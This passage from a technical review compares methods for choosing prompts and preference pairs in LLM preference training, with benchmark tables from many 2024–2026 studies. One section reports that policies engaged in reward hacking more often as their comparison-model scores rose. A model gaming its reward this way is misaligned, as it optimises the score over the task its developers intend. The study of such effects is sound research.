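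| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

The difficult prompts by themselves improved every model, but they helped Tulu and Mistral less than easier prompts did, and helped Llama almost as much. Tulu scored from 28.2 to 30.8 across the three samples of easier prompts, so its 5.3-point gap between easier and difficult prompts is probably real, while Llama's 0.5-point gap could easily be chance.

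Xiao and colleagues attribute Llama's result to greater capacity, in agreement with Gao and colleagues. But Tulu and Llama both have 8 billion parameters. The Tulu version had gone through only supervised fine-tuning, whereas Meta had already trained the Llama model on preferences. So the prompts worth including may change during training, even for a model of fixed size.

Leaving out the hardest quarter gave Tulu and Mistral slightly better results than training on everything. A larger cut helped more:

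| Model and benchmark | All prompts | Random 30% | Easiest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, AlpacaEval 2 | 34.4 | 33.5 | 38.9 |
| Tulu, Arena-Hard | 38.8 | 34.1 | 40.1 |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | 29.2 | 27.9 | 31.4 |
| Mistral, Arena-Hard | 21.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

Discarding 70% of the prompts at random lowered each model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by only about a point, so most of UltraFeedback adds little on that benchmark. Keeping the easiest 30% raised the win rate by 4.5 points for Tulu and 2.2 for Mistral. With two other reward models, Tulu gained 2.5 to 3 points. Xiao and colleagues tried several cut-offs, and 30% gave both models their best AlpacaEval 2 score, so those gains may be somewhat inflated. The gains on Arena-Hard were small, at 1.3 and 1.9 points.

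The Tulu results are also hard to reconcile with one another. A random sample of about 15,000 easier prompts gave a win rate of 29.5, while one of about 18,000 prompts from the whole set, including difficult ones, gave 33.5. The extra 3,000 prompts seem too few to explain the 4-point difference, which is nearly as large as the gain from selection.

Xiao and colleagues also tried to make the difficult prompts more useful. Training on easy prompts first and difficult ones later gave Tulu a win rate of 33.8, slightly below the 34.4 from ordinary training on all prompts. For the most difficult prompts, choosing the best of 20 responses instead of five gave win rates of 33.6 and 33.2 in two versions of the experiment. Taking the chosen responses from the much larger Llama-3-70B gave 34.4 and 26.1.

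They conclude that the limit is the model's capacity, not the quality of the chosen responses. But if a model can't solve a problem, 20 attempts may be no better than five. Responses from another model also differ in style and vocabulary, so the policy can learn to tell chosen from rejected by style alone. These two remedies failed, but good answers closer to the model's own style might still work.

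### Filtering by the rejected response

Yu and colleagues set out to remove low-quality prompts. They reasoned that an unclear prompt leads to poor and highly varied responses, because the model has to guess what the user wants. Their filter, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), keeps a prompt if the rejected response in its preference pair is long and has a high reward, and the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses is small.

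In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each of 20,000 WildChat prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst. Yu and colleagues set each of the three cut-offs at the median, which left 4,538 prompts. They compared the filter with several others:

| Selection | Prompts | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
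| RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |
| Prompts that a large model judges useful | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| Complex prompts, with at least two topic tags | 10,000 | 46.3 | 39.0 | 42.4 |
| Diverse prompts, with a cap on each topic tag | 9,952 | 40.1 | 40.4 | 43.4 |
| No filter, but a less poor rejected response | 20,000 | 48.2 | 40.7 | 44.5 |

RIP clearly beats the alternatives only on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard and WildBench, every alternative in the table also improved on unfiltered data, and some came within about a point of RIP. In the last row, Yu and colleagues kept every prompt but took the rejected response from the bottom quarter of the scores instead of using the lowest-scoring one. That change alone produced more than half of RIP's gain on Arena-Hard and nearly three-quarters of it on WildBench. Part of the benefit on those benchmarks may therefore come from avoiding very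 poor rejected responses, which doesn't require removing any prompts.

On HelpSteer2, where people had rated the responses, RIP also raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.2 to 34.6. The final version for this dataset used only one of the three measures, the length of the rejected response.

Yu and colleagues filtered 40,000 WildChat prompts down to 17,725 for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in any of these studies. This raised its length-controlled win rate from 54.3 to 67.7 and its Arena-Hard score from 70.5 to 82.9. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the best share of the data to train on rose by about eight percentage points with each doubling of model size. If that trend continued, a model of around 70 billion parameters would do best with all the pairs in their small, curated dataset. Raw WildChat is much messier, and Yu and colleagues' result suggests that even a model of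 that size benefits from careful filtering of such data.

RIP does remove many low-quality prompts. Two large models rated 22.9% of the unfiltered prompts as low-quality, and only 8.9% of those that remained. Some of the removed prompts were film scripts or story excerpts with no request at all. But the filter also removed most or all of some groups of similar prompts that were perfectly clear:

- 646 prompts asked for a very short, concise reply to a chat message. Good replies to these prompts are short, so they fail the length test.
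- 466 prompts mostly asked for comic stories about fictional characters, often crude ones. Yu and colleagues think that the model was reluctant to answer them in detail.

The reward-gap test removed a brief technical request for a "delegating fb group" script but kept a more specific technical question about an "access denied" error when uploading files to a server. Yu and colleagues note that prompts with a large gap aren't necessarily low-quality.

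The filter removed every unsafe prompt, defined as any prompt that either of two large models refused to answer at least once in three attempts. These prompts made up 12.3% of the unfiltered data. They fail two of the three tests because refusals are short and score low. Preference training therefore includes no examples of how to respond to such requests. Yu and colleagues leave safety evaluations to future work, so the effect on the model's behaviour is unknown.

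Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Cartography for Large Language Model Alignment*, also favoured prompts with consistently good responses. They used embeddings to compare four responses to each UltraFeedback prompt with GPT-4o's answer, and kept the third of the prompts whose responses were close to that answer and varied little. Trained on this third with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, Llama-3-8B won 50.9% of its comparisons with GPT-3.5 Turbo on MT-Bench, against 47.5% with the full data and 33.1% with a random third. With ordinary DPO, the selection made little difference: the model won 48.1% with the selected third, 49.4% with the full data and 47.5% with a random third. Similarity to one model's answer is also a poor guide to quality for creative requests, since two good stories can have little in common.

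These filters remove different pairs. If a pair's two responses are almost equally good, the policy's implied gap between them will probably be near 0. This gives a fairly high loss, so Selective DPO is likely to discard the pair. RIP and the filter from Lee and colleagues keep such pairs as long as both responses are good. The benefits of Selective DPO and RIP therefore can't both depend on how they treat close pairs. Both methods may instead help because they remove bad data, such as pairs with wrong labels or empty prompts.

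### Rare prompts under a difficulty filter

None of these experiments selected prompts by how often users send them. The nearest test is the cap on topic tags in Yu and colleagues' comparison, which made common topics less dominant by allowing at most three prompts per tag. It counted only tags that appeared more than six times in the data. The cap gave the lowest AlpacaEval 2 score in the table but raised Arena-Hard and WildBench scores by about 2 points each. Because it also halved the data and ignored the rarest tags, it is weak evidence about the rarest prompts.

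Selective DPO may still remove rare prompts more often than common ones, because its measure of difficulty depends on the other pairs in the dataset. If one in 3,000 UltraFeedback prompts were about visas, there would be about 20 such pairs, and each copy of the model would train on about ten of them. Each copy would train on about 3,000 pairs from a topic that made up a tenth of the data. The copies would probably have higher losses on the visa pairs even if visa questions were no harder to learn. This wouldn't apply to visa pairs with an obviously bad rejected response, since the copies can learn to recognise such responses from other prompts.

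General benchmarks would barely show the damage. A kind of prompt that makes up 1% of AlpacaEval 2 covers about eight of its 805 prompts. If a model went from winning half of those comparisons to winning none, its overall win rate would fall by half a percentage point, much less than the spread between Xiao and colleagues' three samples of easier prompts. The gains on Arena-Hard show that filtering needn't harm performance on demanding prompts in general, but most Arena-Hard prompts concern coding, which is well represented in the usual training data.

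Developers could separate the effects of difficulty and rarity by sorting the prompts into kinds and removing the most difficult half of each, so that every kind keeps its share of the data. If the model still improved as much, the benefit would come from removing difficult pairs, not from removing whole kinds of prompt. Separate scores for the rare kinds would then show whether halving their pairs hurts the model's performance on them more than keeping the easier pairs helps it.

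## Evidence that difficult or uncertain prompts teach more, and why results conflict

Three studies from 2025 support training on the kind of data that Selective DPO and similar filters discard. One kept prompts on which the model scored badly against a reference answer, another kept prompts whose responses varied most in reward, and the third kept preference pairs that a model could barely rank. The resulting models usually did at least as well as models trained on far more data. All three selected data by difficulty or uncertainty, not by how rarely users send a prompt.

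### Pre-PPO

Shen and colleagues developed the selection method Pre-PPO after 5 million extra prompts failed to improve their policy. The smaller of their two models, with about 25 billion parameters, scored 37.7 on their tests with or without the extra prompts.

A comparison model scored each answer from 0 to 1 against a reference, with 0.5 for a tie. For mathematics and other reasoning tasks, the reference was a known correct answer. For tasks such as creative writing, it was the answer that an ordinary reward model rated best among several generated by the model before reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues inspected the answers that scored above 0.5 and found that reward hacking became more frequent and more severe as the score rose.

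Pre-PPO first normalises the scores within each domain, so that it doesn't just pick prompts from the domain to which the comparison model gives the lowest scores. It then keeps the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts, about 500,000, and adds them to the original million. To save compute, Shen and colleagues also used the smaller model's scores to choose prompts for the larger model, which has about 150 billion parameters.

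They also changed the training order, starting with code, then adding mathematics, then everything else. Together, the two changes raised the overall score by 1.1 to 1.4 points for both models on both test sets. In a human evaluation of the larger model, the score rose from 64.4 to 67.6 (p = 0.01).

Most of the larger model's gain came from the choice of prompts. The table gives its scores on the harder test set.

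| Subject | Original prompts | With Pre-PPO | With Pre-PPO and early mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 34.0 | 35.1 | 35.4 |
| Science and mathematics | 28.0 | 30.8 | 31.9 |
| Coding | 48.5 | 49.5 | 50.7 |
| Instruction following | 36.3 | 35.9 | 36.4 |
| Out-of-distribution tasks | 35.0 | 37.9 | 37.1 |

Starting training with mathematics and code raised scores in those subjects by about a point each but raised the overall score by only 0.3 points. With the smaller model, Pre-PPO made no difference for the first 2,000 training steps. After that, performance levelled off with the original prompts but kept improving with Pre-PPO until about step 4,000.

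Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% made the results noticeably worse, so the higher-scoring prompts did some harm. The ablations don't include a random 10% of the new prompts, which would show how much the model learns from the low-scoring prompts themselves.

A later analysis by Shen and colleagues suggests which discarded prompts were harmful. They sampled five answers to each prompt and measured how much the wording differed. In creative writing and role play, the prompts with the most varied answers had the highest scores, so Pre-PPO tended to discard them. In mathematics and logic, it tended to discard prompts whose answers differed only slightly. Restoring the discarded mathematics and logic prompts improved performance slightly, so they attributed the harm to the creative prompts. Creative tasks also have no correct answer to check against. Pre-PPO is therefore better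 evidence that prompts with easily hacked rewards do harm than that difficult prompts teach more.

### Preference variance

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, select prompts by how strongly a reward model prefers some responses to others. For each prompt $x$, the policy writes $n$ responses, five in most of their analysis. A reward model $r_\phi$ then gives the probability $\hat p_{ij} = \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_i)-r_\phi(x,y_j))$ that response $y_i$ beats response $y_j$. The preference variance is

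$$\widehat{\mathrm{PVar}}(x) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\Big(\hat p_{ij}-\frac12\Big)^2$$

The variance is 0 if all the responses are equally good, and it can't exceed 0.25. Guo and colleagues give "Are you an AI assistant?" as an example of a low-variance prompt, because the answers are nearly all alike. A question about how to hack a computer has high variance if the model sometimes complies and sometimes refuses.

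Preference variance differs from the gap between the best and worst responses. If four of five responses are equally good and the fifth has a reward 5 points lower, the variance is about 0.10. If two are equally good and the other three are 5 points lower, the largest gap is still 5, but the variance is about 0.15. A single terrible response therefore raises the variance less than a nearly even mix of good and bad ones.

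The theoretical argument is that prompts with low variance produce small DPO updates. Guo and colleagues state the bound

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x)\rVert \le C(x,\theta)\,\mathrm{PVar}_\theta(x)^{1/3}$$

where $\mathrm{PVar}_\theta$ uses the policy's own implied rewards. The factor $C$ depends on $\beta$, the maximum response length and how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. The proof divides the response pairs by a threshold $c$. Pairs with a preference probability within $c$ of 1/2 contribute at most an amount proportional to $c$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the other pairs make up at most a share $\mathrm{PVar}_\theta/c^2$ of the total. The sum of the two contributions is smallest when $c$ is proportional to the cube root of the variance. An eightfold drop in variance therefore halves the bound.

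An upper bound can't show that prompts with high variance produce large updates, let alone useful ones. This bound also conflicts with the first step of ordinary DPO training, when the policy equals the reference model. Every implied gap is then 0, so $\mathrm{PVar}_\theta$ is 0 for every prompt and the bound implies a zero gradient. But every pair has a weight of 0.5 at that step, so the gradient is zero only if the directions of the pairs cancel. They would cancel if the labels were random, but informative labels consistently favour some kinds of response over others.

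A second bound replaces the policy's variance with the reward model's variance plus several error terms. One of these terms is twice the largest difference between the policy's implied rewards and the reward model's. A difference of 0.2 adds 0.4 to the bound, which is more than the variance can ever add, so the evidence for the method has to come from the experiments.

In the main experiments, Guo and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best and worst responses to each prompt and trained with DPO on different halves of the prompts. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

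| Model | Prompts | Highest variance | Random | Lowest variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

The half with the highest variance beat the random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points. On Arena-Hard, it won by 1.2 to 2.4 points. The differences all favor the high-variance half, but the smallest could easily be due to chance.

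Guo and colleagues also trained Llama on the existing UltraFeedback labels, which they call human annotations although GPT-4 produced them. Training on the tenth of the prompts with the highest variance gave a length-controlled win rate of 34.3, against 32.5 for the full set, and an Arena-Hard score of 30.3 against 28.8. With the full set, the raw win rate peaked at 36.5 and ended at 36.4, so overtraining doesn't explain the difference. But the experiment had no random tenth for comparison, and a smaller dataset can sometimes do better however its prompts are chosen.

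### Small implied reward gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) include that comparison in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, but they select preference pairs instead of prompts. Their method uses an existing DPO-trained model and its reference model to calculate the implicit reward gap for every pair, then trains a different model on the tenth of pairs with the smallest gaps.

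Qi and colleagues argue that these pairs provide the strongest training signal because, if no gaps are negative, the factor $\sigma(-\text{gap})$ in the DPO gradient is largest at a gap of 0. But real data contain pairs with negative gaps, where the scoring model scores the rejected response higher, and the method ranks these pairs first. If more than a tenth of the pairs have negative gaps, the method selects only those pairs. Since the DPO loss rises as the gap falls, these are exactly the pairs that Selective DPO would discard if it used the same scoring model.

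They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model with DPO on four datasets. SHP has human labels, and the other three have synthetic labels. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Preference data | Smallest gaps, 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

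Selection by small gaps beat random selection by about 1 point on every dataset. On Skywork, even a random tenth of the data beat the full dataset by 1.5 points, so beating the full dataset doesn't necessarily show that a selection rule works.

When Qi and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter reward models, the selected tenth of the data again beat a random tenth on all four datasets but fell slightly behind the full data on three. On Skywork, accuracy on difficult chat prompts was 77.9% with the selected pairs and 68.9% with all the data. On reasoning prompts, accuracy was 61.4% with the selected pairs, 63.4% with random ones and 83.5% with all the data. In this case, reasoning needed far more pairs than either subset supplied.

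The pairs with the very smallest gaps appear to be harmful. On SHP, a reward model trained on the lowest 5% reached 62.8% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10% and 70.1% for all pairs. Wrong labels are a plausible cause of the drop, since Gao and colleagues found probable errors among their highest-loss pairs. A lack of data probably doesn't explain it, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and 7,700 Skywork pairs were enough to reach 75.9%.

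In Qi and colleagues' DPO experiment, a version of Selective DPO did no better than random selection on any of the four datasets. They describe this version as choosing pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty, and they kept 10% of the data. Gao and colleagues' original method ranked pairs by validation loss and kept half, so the result doesn't directly test it.

### Where the findings clash

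The table sets these studies beside those that discard difficult data. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Study | What it measures | Size | Training | Source of reward or labels | Benchmarks | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Low score against a reference answer | 25, 150 | PPO | Verifiers and a learned comparison model | In-house tests | Keeping the lowest-scoring new prompts helps |
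| Guo and colleagues | Varied rewards across responses | 7, 8 | DPO | Reward model, or GPT-4 labels | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard | Keeping high-variance prompts helps |
| Qi and colleagues | Small implied gap between two responses | 2, 8 | Reward model, DPO | Existing labels | RewardBench, AlpacaEval 2 | Keeping small-gap pairs beats random selection |
| Gao and colleagues | High validation loss | 7–9 | DPO | Existing labels | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard | Dropping high-loss pairs helps |
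| Xiao and colleagues | Low average reward | 7, 8 | DPO | Reward model | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard | Dropping low-reward prompts helps two models |
| Yu and colleagues | Short or poor rejected response, or large reward gap | 8, 70 | DPO | Reward model or human ratings | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, WildBench | Dropping these prompts helps |

The studies conflict on two points. Low-scoring prompts improved the policy in Pre-PPO, but Xiao and colleagues found them less useful than other prompts. Guo and colleagues seek out prompts whose responses vary in reward, whereas Yu and colleagues, who developed the RIP filter, treat that variation as a sign that the prompt is unclear. Guo and colleagues give the hacking question as an example of a high-variance prompt, but RIP removed all prompts of this kind.

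### Model capacity

The models in the Pre-PPO study are at least three times as large as those Xiao and colleagues trained. A larger model can learn from prompts that are too difficult for a smaller one. Gao and colleagues' experiments support this idea, because larger models did best with a larger share of the data.

In the Pre-PPO study, however, model size made little difference. On the harder test set, the smaller model gained 1.2 points and the larger gained 1.4. Choosing the larger model's prompts using the smaller model's scores may have reduced the larger model's gain. Shen and colleagues didn't test a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so model size remains a plausible but untested explanation for the first conflict.

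It can't explain the conflict over variance, since both Guo and colleagues and Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. It also can't explain why Qi and colleagues benefited from difficult UltraFeedback pairs while Xiao and colleagues did better without difficult UltraFeedback prompts, since both used the same Tulu model. These last two studies measured difficulty differently, and a pair can have a small gap even when both of its responses score well.

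The scores in these papers aren't directly comparable either. Before preference training, this Tulu model had a length-controlled win rate of 18.1 in Xiao and colleagues' paper and 2.6 in Qi and colleagues', so only differences within each paper are informative.

### Relative and absolute scores

Pre-PPO compares the policy's answer with a reference answer, while Xiao and colleagues average the rewards of the policy's own answers. The two methods can rank the same prompts in opposite order. Suppose the policy's answers to one prompt average a reward of −2 and the reference answer gets −1.8, while on another prompt they average 3 and the reference gets 6. The first prompt has the lower average reward, but the second has more room for improvement because the policy trails the reference by 3 instead of 0.2.

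A low average can also reflect how the reward model scores a whole category of prompts. Shen and colleagues partly corrected for this by normalising by domain. But Xiao and colleagues checked their scores with a second reward model and GPT-4o, and the results suggest that the scores weren't arbitrary. Testing this explanation would require training the same policy on prompts chosen by each kind of score.

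A similar distinction applies to preference pairs, since a small gap between the policy's implied rewards for two responses doesn't by itself show whether there is a real difference left to learn. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine this gap with the gap from a separate reward model. Their measure, alignment potential, is high when the reward model scores the two responses clearly differently and the policy's implied rewards don't yet reflect that difference. They report that selecting pairs by this measure worked better than selecting by existing measures across several base models and training objectives.

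*Less is More* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the implied gap and the reward model's gap. Some pairs with a large positive implied gap had a strongly negative gap under the reward model. Two papers that select for a "small reward gap" may therefore choose very different pairs.

### Checkable and learned rewards

A verifier checks an answer directly, for instance by running code against tests. If every answer to a difficult problem is wrong, the verifier gives them all the same score, so the prompt has little effect on the policy. A learned reward model still ranks the wrong answers, perhaps by style, and DPO then trains the policy to prefer the highest-ranked one.

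On difficult problems, both answers in a preference pair are often wrong. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, five attempts have about a 5% chance of including a correct answer, so about 95% of the resulting pairs consist of two wrong answers. Twenty attempts raise the chance to only 18%, which may help to explain why extra attempts didn't make difficult prompts useful in Xiao and colleagues' experiments.

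Shen and colleagues found that the type of reward affected how long training kept improving scores. Scores on tasks with verifiers improved throughout. When the comparison model could refer to a correct answer, scores improved until about step 2,800. With an ordinary reward model, or a comparison model that had only the earlier model's best answer, they improved until about step 2,100 and then fell.

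*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, similarly found that including mathematics prompts in training with a learned reward reduced performance on AIME25, a mathematics benchmark, by 2%. Prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. Although these prompts were rare in the reward model's data, the policy may have been able to answer them well.

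Difficult questions can be useful when their answers can be checked. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on factual questions, sampled 128 answers to each question before training, then trained on questions with different numbers of correct answers. Questions the model had rarely or never answered correctly contributed more to the gains.

This explanation has the best support of those proposed for the first conflict, but the evidence is indirect. Pre-PPO also selected creative prompts that had no correct answer to check. The type of reward can't explain the conflict over variance, because Guo et al. and Yu et al. both relied mainly on learned rewards.

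### Fixed and fresh responses

In PPO, the policy generates new answers throughout training. If it starts to solve a difficult prompt, the successful answers become training data. In DPO on a fixed dataset, the policy keeps learning from the original pair of responses, even if it could now write a better answer than either.

The delayed benefit of Pre-PPO fits this explanation. So does *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025), which divided prompts by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. Perplexity is closer to rarity than the other measures of difficulty are, although it also depends on wording. Training on low-perplexity prompts gave better results at first on AIME24, an earlier edition of the mathematics benchmark, so an experiment that stopped early would have favoured them. Later, the Qwen models answered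 many of the low-perplexity prompts correctly every time, so those prompts provided less signal than the high-perplexity ones.

But fresh responses aren't enough to make uncertain prompts better. Oh and colleagues also used fresh responses, and their uncertainty-based selection usually did no better than random selection. The difference between fresh and fixed responses also can't explain the conflict over variance, because both studies used fixed pairs. Training on the same difficult prompts with fixed and fresh responses, using the same reward model, would isolate the effect of fresh responses.

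### Unclear prompts counted as difficult

Unclear prompts tend to get poor and varied answers, so they would count as difficult by average reward and as informative by preference variance, even though there is no right answer to learn. Yu and colleagues' raw WildChat prompts included many low-quality ones, whereas UltraFeedback is more carefully curated. This might explain why high variance seemed harmful with WildChat and useful with UltraFeedback.

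Guo and colleagues' results on Chatbot Arena count against this explanation. The Chatbot Arena prompts also came from real users, so unclear ones should have made selection by variance less effective. But for both models, the gains over random selection were larger there than on UltraFeedback. The Chatbot Arena prompts may have been clearer than those in WildChat, but Guo and colleagues didn't measure clarity.

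*Rufus-Air* (2026), a post-training recipe for an open model, reports that unfiltered prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data noticeably reduced other abilities, especially coding. The cause could be low-quality prompts or a mix of topics with too little code. The finding supports filtering a prompt set before training, but it doesn't establish that unclear prompts caused the damage.

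Very poor rejected responses may explain more of the conflict over variance. Choosing a less poor rejected response, without removing any prompts, produced much of RIP's gain on Arena-Hard and WildBench. A single terrible response has a limited effect on preference variance, but it sets the low end of the gap between the best and worst responses. In Guo and colleagues' six comparisons on two other datasets, selecting prompts by variance gave a length-controlled win rate 0.4 to 2.1 points higher than selecting them by the largest gap.

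Both studies could be right. A mixture of good and bad responses may be informative even if comparing against one terrible response teaches little. This is conjecture, but developers could test it by keeping the high-variance prompts, avoiding the worst response when forming each pair, and checking whether performance improves further.

### Value for a particular model

The same pair may also have a different value for different models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimate the value of a pair $d$ by its influence on held-out preference data:

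$$\mathrm{IF}(d) \approx \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(\theta)^\top \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta;d)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ is the average loss on the validation pairs and $\ell(\theta;d)$ is the loss on the pair $d$. If the influence is positive, a small training step on the pair should also reduce the validation loss. The full formula corrects for the curvature of the training loss, but Zhang and colleagues leave out this correction because it takes too much computation.

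One study computed the influence of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs on two models with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, then trained each model further on the lowest, middle or highest third of the pairs by influence. Training on the lowest third increased the loss on separate test pairs and made the average reward gap negative. Training on the highest third reduced the test loss at first but later increased it, which suggests overfitting. Only training on the middle third steadily reduced the test loss.

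The pairs with the most positive influence may do worse because the validation labels are imperfect, so matching them perfectly isn't always desirable. Zhang and colleagues also found that influence tended to rise with the implied reward gap early in training, although this correlation was much weaker by the fifth epoch. Their results suggest a compromise between keeping only the pairs with the smallest gaps, as Qi and colleagues do, and keeping only the easiest pairs.

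Computing influence for the 5,000 pairs took about 10 hours with the 1-billion-parameter model, so Zhang and colleagues developed a filter that took about five minutes. It calculates each pair's implied gap and how much lower the pair's loss is under a copy of the model trained on the validation data, then keeps pairs in the middle range on both measures. The table shows each model's length-controlled win rate against its own supervised starting point on the AlpacaEval prompts.

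| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 78.4 | 63.9 |
| Random 64% | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| Selected 64% | 87.1 | 71.5 |
| The other 36% | 61.2 | 58.3 |

The selected pairs were clearly better than a random sample of the same size. However, the filter also used 12,227 labelled validation pairs that weren't in the full training set, so it had access to more labels than the models it was compared with.

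Zhang and colleagues tested Huang and colleagues' measure in the same set-up. It gave win rates of 80.9 for Llama and 71.1 for Qwen. Both were higher than the win rates from training on all the pairs, and the Qwen result nearly matched that of the new filter. This is some independent evidence that selecting pairs by combining the policy's gap with a reward model's gap works better than training on all of them.

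Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair's value depends on the model, so the same pair can help one model and harm another. The pairs they selected for different models overlapped more within the Pythia family than between families. A filter based on GPT-4's scores also raised Llama's win rate from 78.4 to 81.1 but left Qwen's almost unchanged. Training each model on the pairs selected for the other would test the conclusion more directly.

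Qi and colleagues infer nearly the opposite, that pairs difficult for one model are generally difficult for others. They selected Skywork pairs with three scoring models, and the resulting reward models were 74.9% to 75.9% accurate, compared with 71.9% for random selection. But different subsets could produce similar accuracy, so this doesn't show that the scoring models ranked the pairs alike. *Less is More* did find a strong correlation between the implied gaps of 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models. A smaller model from the same family may therefore be reasonable for selecting data, but a model from another family is riskier.

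### Comparisons from 2026

More recent work tests selection rules under a common budget. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) used a statistical design to select 175 of 1,000 prompts for DPO training. This selection gave a better trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model than a benchmark selection did. In a separate experiment with several labelling budgets, the design also outperformed an arbitrary choice of pairs. These results favour careful over arbitrary selection, in contrast to Oh and colleagues' results with fresh responses, but they don't establish whether difficult prompts are better than easy ones.

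*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) compares several measures of difficulty. Pairs with a larger gap between the responses' ratings tended to have a larger gap between reward model scores and a higher validation DPO loss, but a smaller distance between the responses' embeddings. A filter based on embeddings could therefore keep pairs that a filter based on ratings would discard. The paper's training method, MixDPO, keeps small-gap pairs but treats them differently from the rest. It performed worse when it used the reward model's gap to identify those pairs, which the paper attributes mainly to the limitations of that reward model.

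## Performance on kinds of prompt that training left out

A filter or a tight labelling budget can remove a kind of prompt from the preference data entirely. This costs nothing if what the model learns from other prompts carries over to the missing kind. For any kind of prompt, the share of the benefit that carries over is

$$\tau = \frac{A_{\text{other}} - A_0}{A_{\text{own}} - A_0}$$

where $A_{\text{own}}$ is the model's score on that kind after training on it, $A_{\text{other}}$ is its score after training only on other data, and $A_0$ is its score before training. For a reward model choosing between two responses, $A_0$ is 50%, the accuracy of guessing. If $\tau$ is 1, developers can skip the kind, and if it is 0, other data don't help with it at all.

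The published scores on prompts that were missing from the training data or scarce in it allow rough estimates of $\tau$. Users may still send such prompts often. Summarising a news article, for example, is a routine request.

### Reward models in another language

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) was an early test that changed prompts and responses separately. It used an open reward model trained on human comparisons of English summaries, and machine-translated the prompts (the posts to summarise), the summaries, or both into French, Spanish and German. The table gives averages over the three languages. The calibration error is the average difference between the model's confidence in its choices and how often they are right.

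| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses reduced performance over three times as much as translating the prompts. If a reward model trained on translated data would also reach 72.3%, then $\tau$ is about 0.91 when only the prompts are translated and 0.65 when both prompts and responses are.

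The small loss of accuracy on translated prompts is only limited evidence that the reward model handles unfamiliar prompts well. LeVine and colleagues also replaced, inserted and deleted words at random, and found that even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than they expected. A reward model that can choose between two summaries without a readable post probably relies on features of the summaries themselves, such as fluency, so its accuracy falls only slightly on unfamiliar prompts partly because it makes little use of any prompt.

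Unfamiliar prompts also tend to get unfamiliar responses, since a question in French usually gets an answer in French. The last row of the table is therefore the best guide to deployment. If the model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence in that row is about 84%, only 3 points below the 87% in English, while its accuracy is 8 points lower. A policy trained on these scores would learn from many judgments that are confident but wrong.

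LeVine and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the scores alone, using $-\log(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two responses. Given one ordinary example and one with a translated prompt, this measure picked out the translated one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Preference training only determines the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so there is little reason to expect their overall level to indicate whether a prompt is familiar.

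This experiment provides little evidence about languages that are scarce on the web, because French, Spanish and German are all well represented there. Translating prompts also leaves their subjects unchanged, whereas a farmer asking about land rights in a less common language may raise a subject that the English data lack as well. Even so, the loss in the table would affect common prompts on a service like ChatGPT if it collected comparisons only in English, because more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly write in another language.

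### Reward models trained on one dataset

A policy trained with DPO implies a reward for each response, so it can also act as a reward model. Developers sometimes use its scores to label response pairs for new prompts. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared this implicit reward model with an explicit one trained on the same data. They trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on one of three datasets, then tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The table shows their accuracies, in percent, averaged over the three models.

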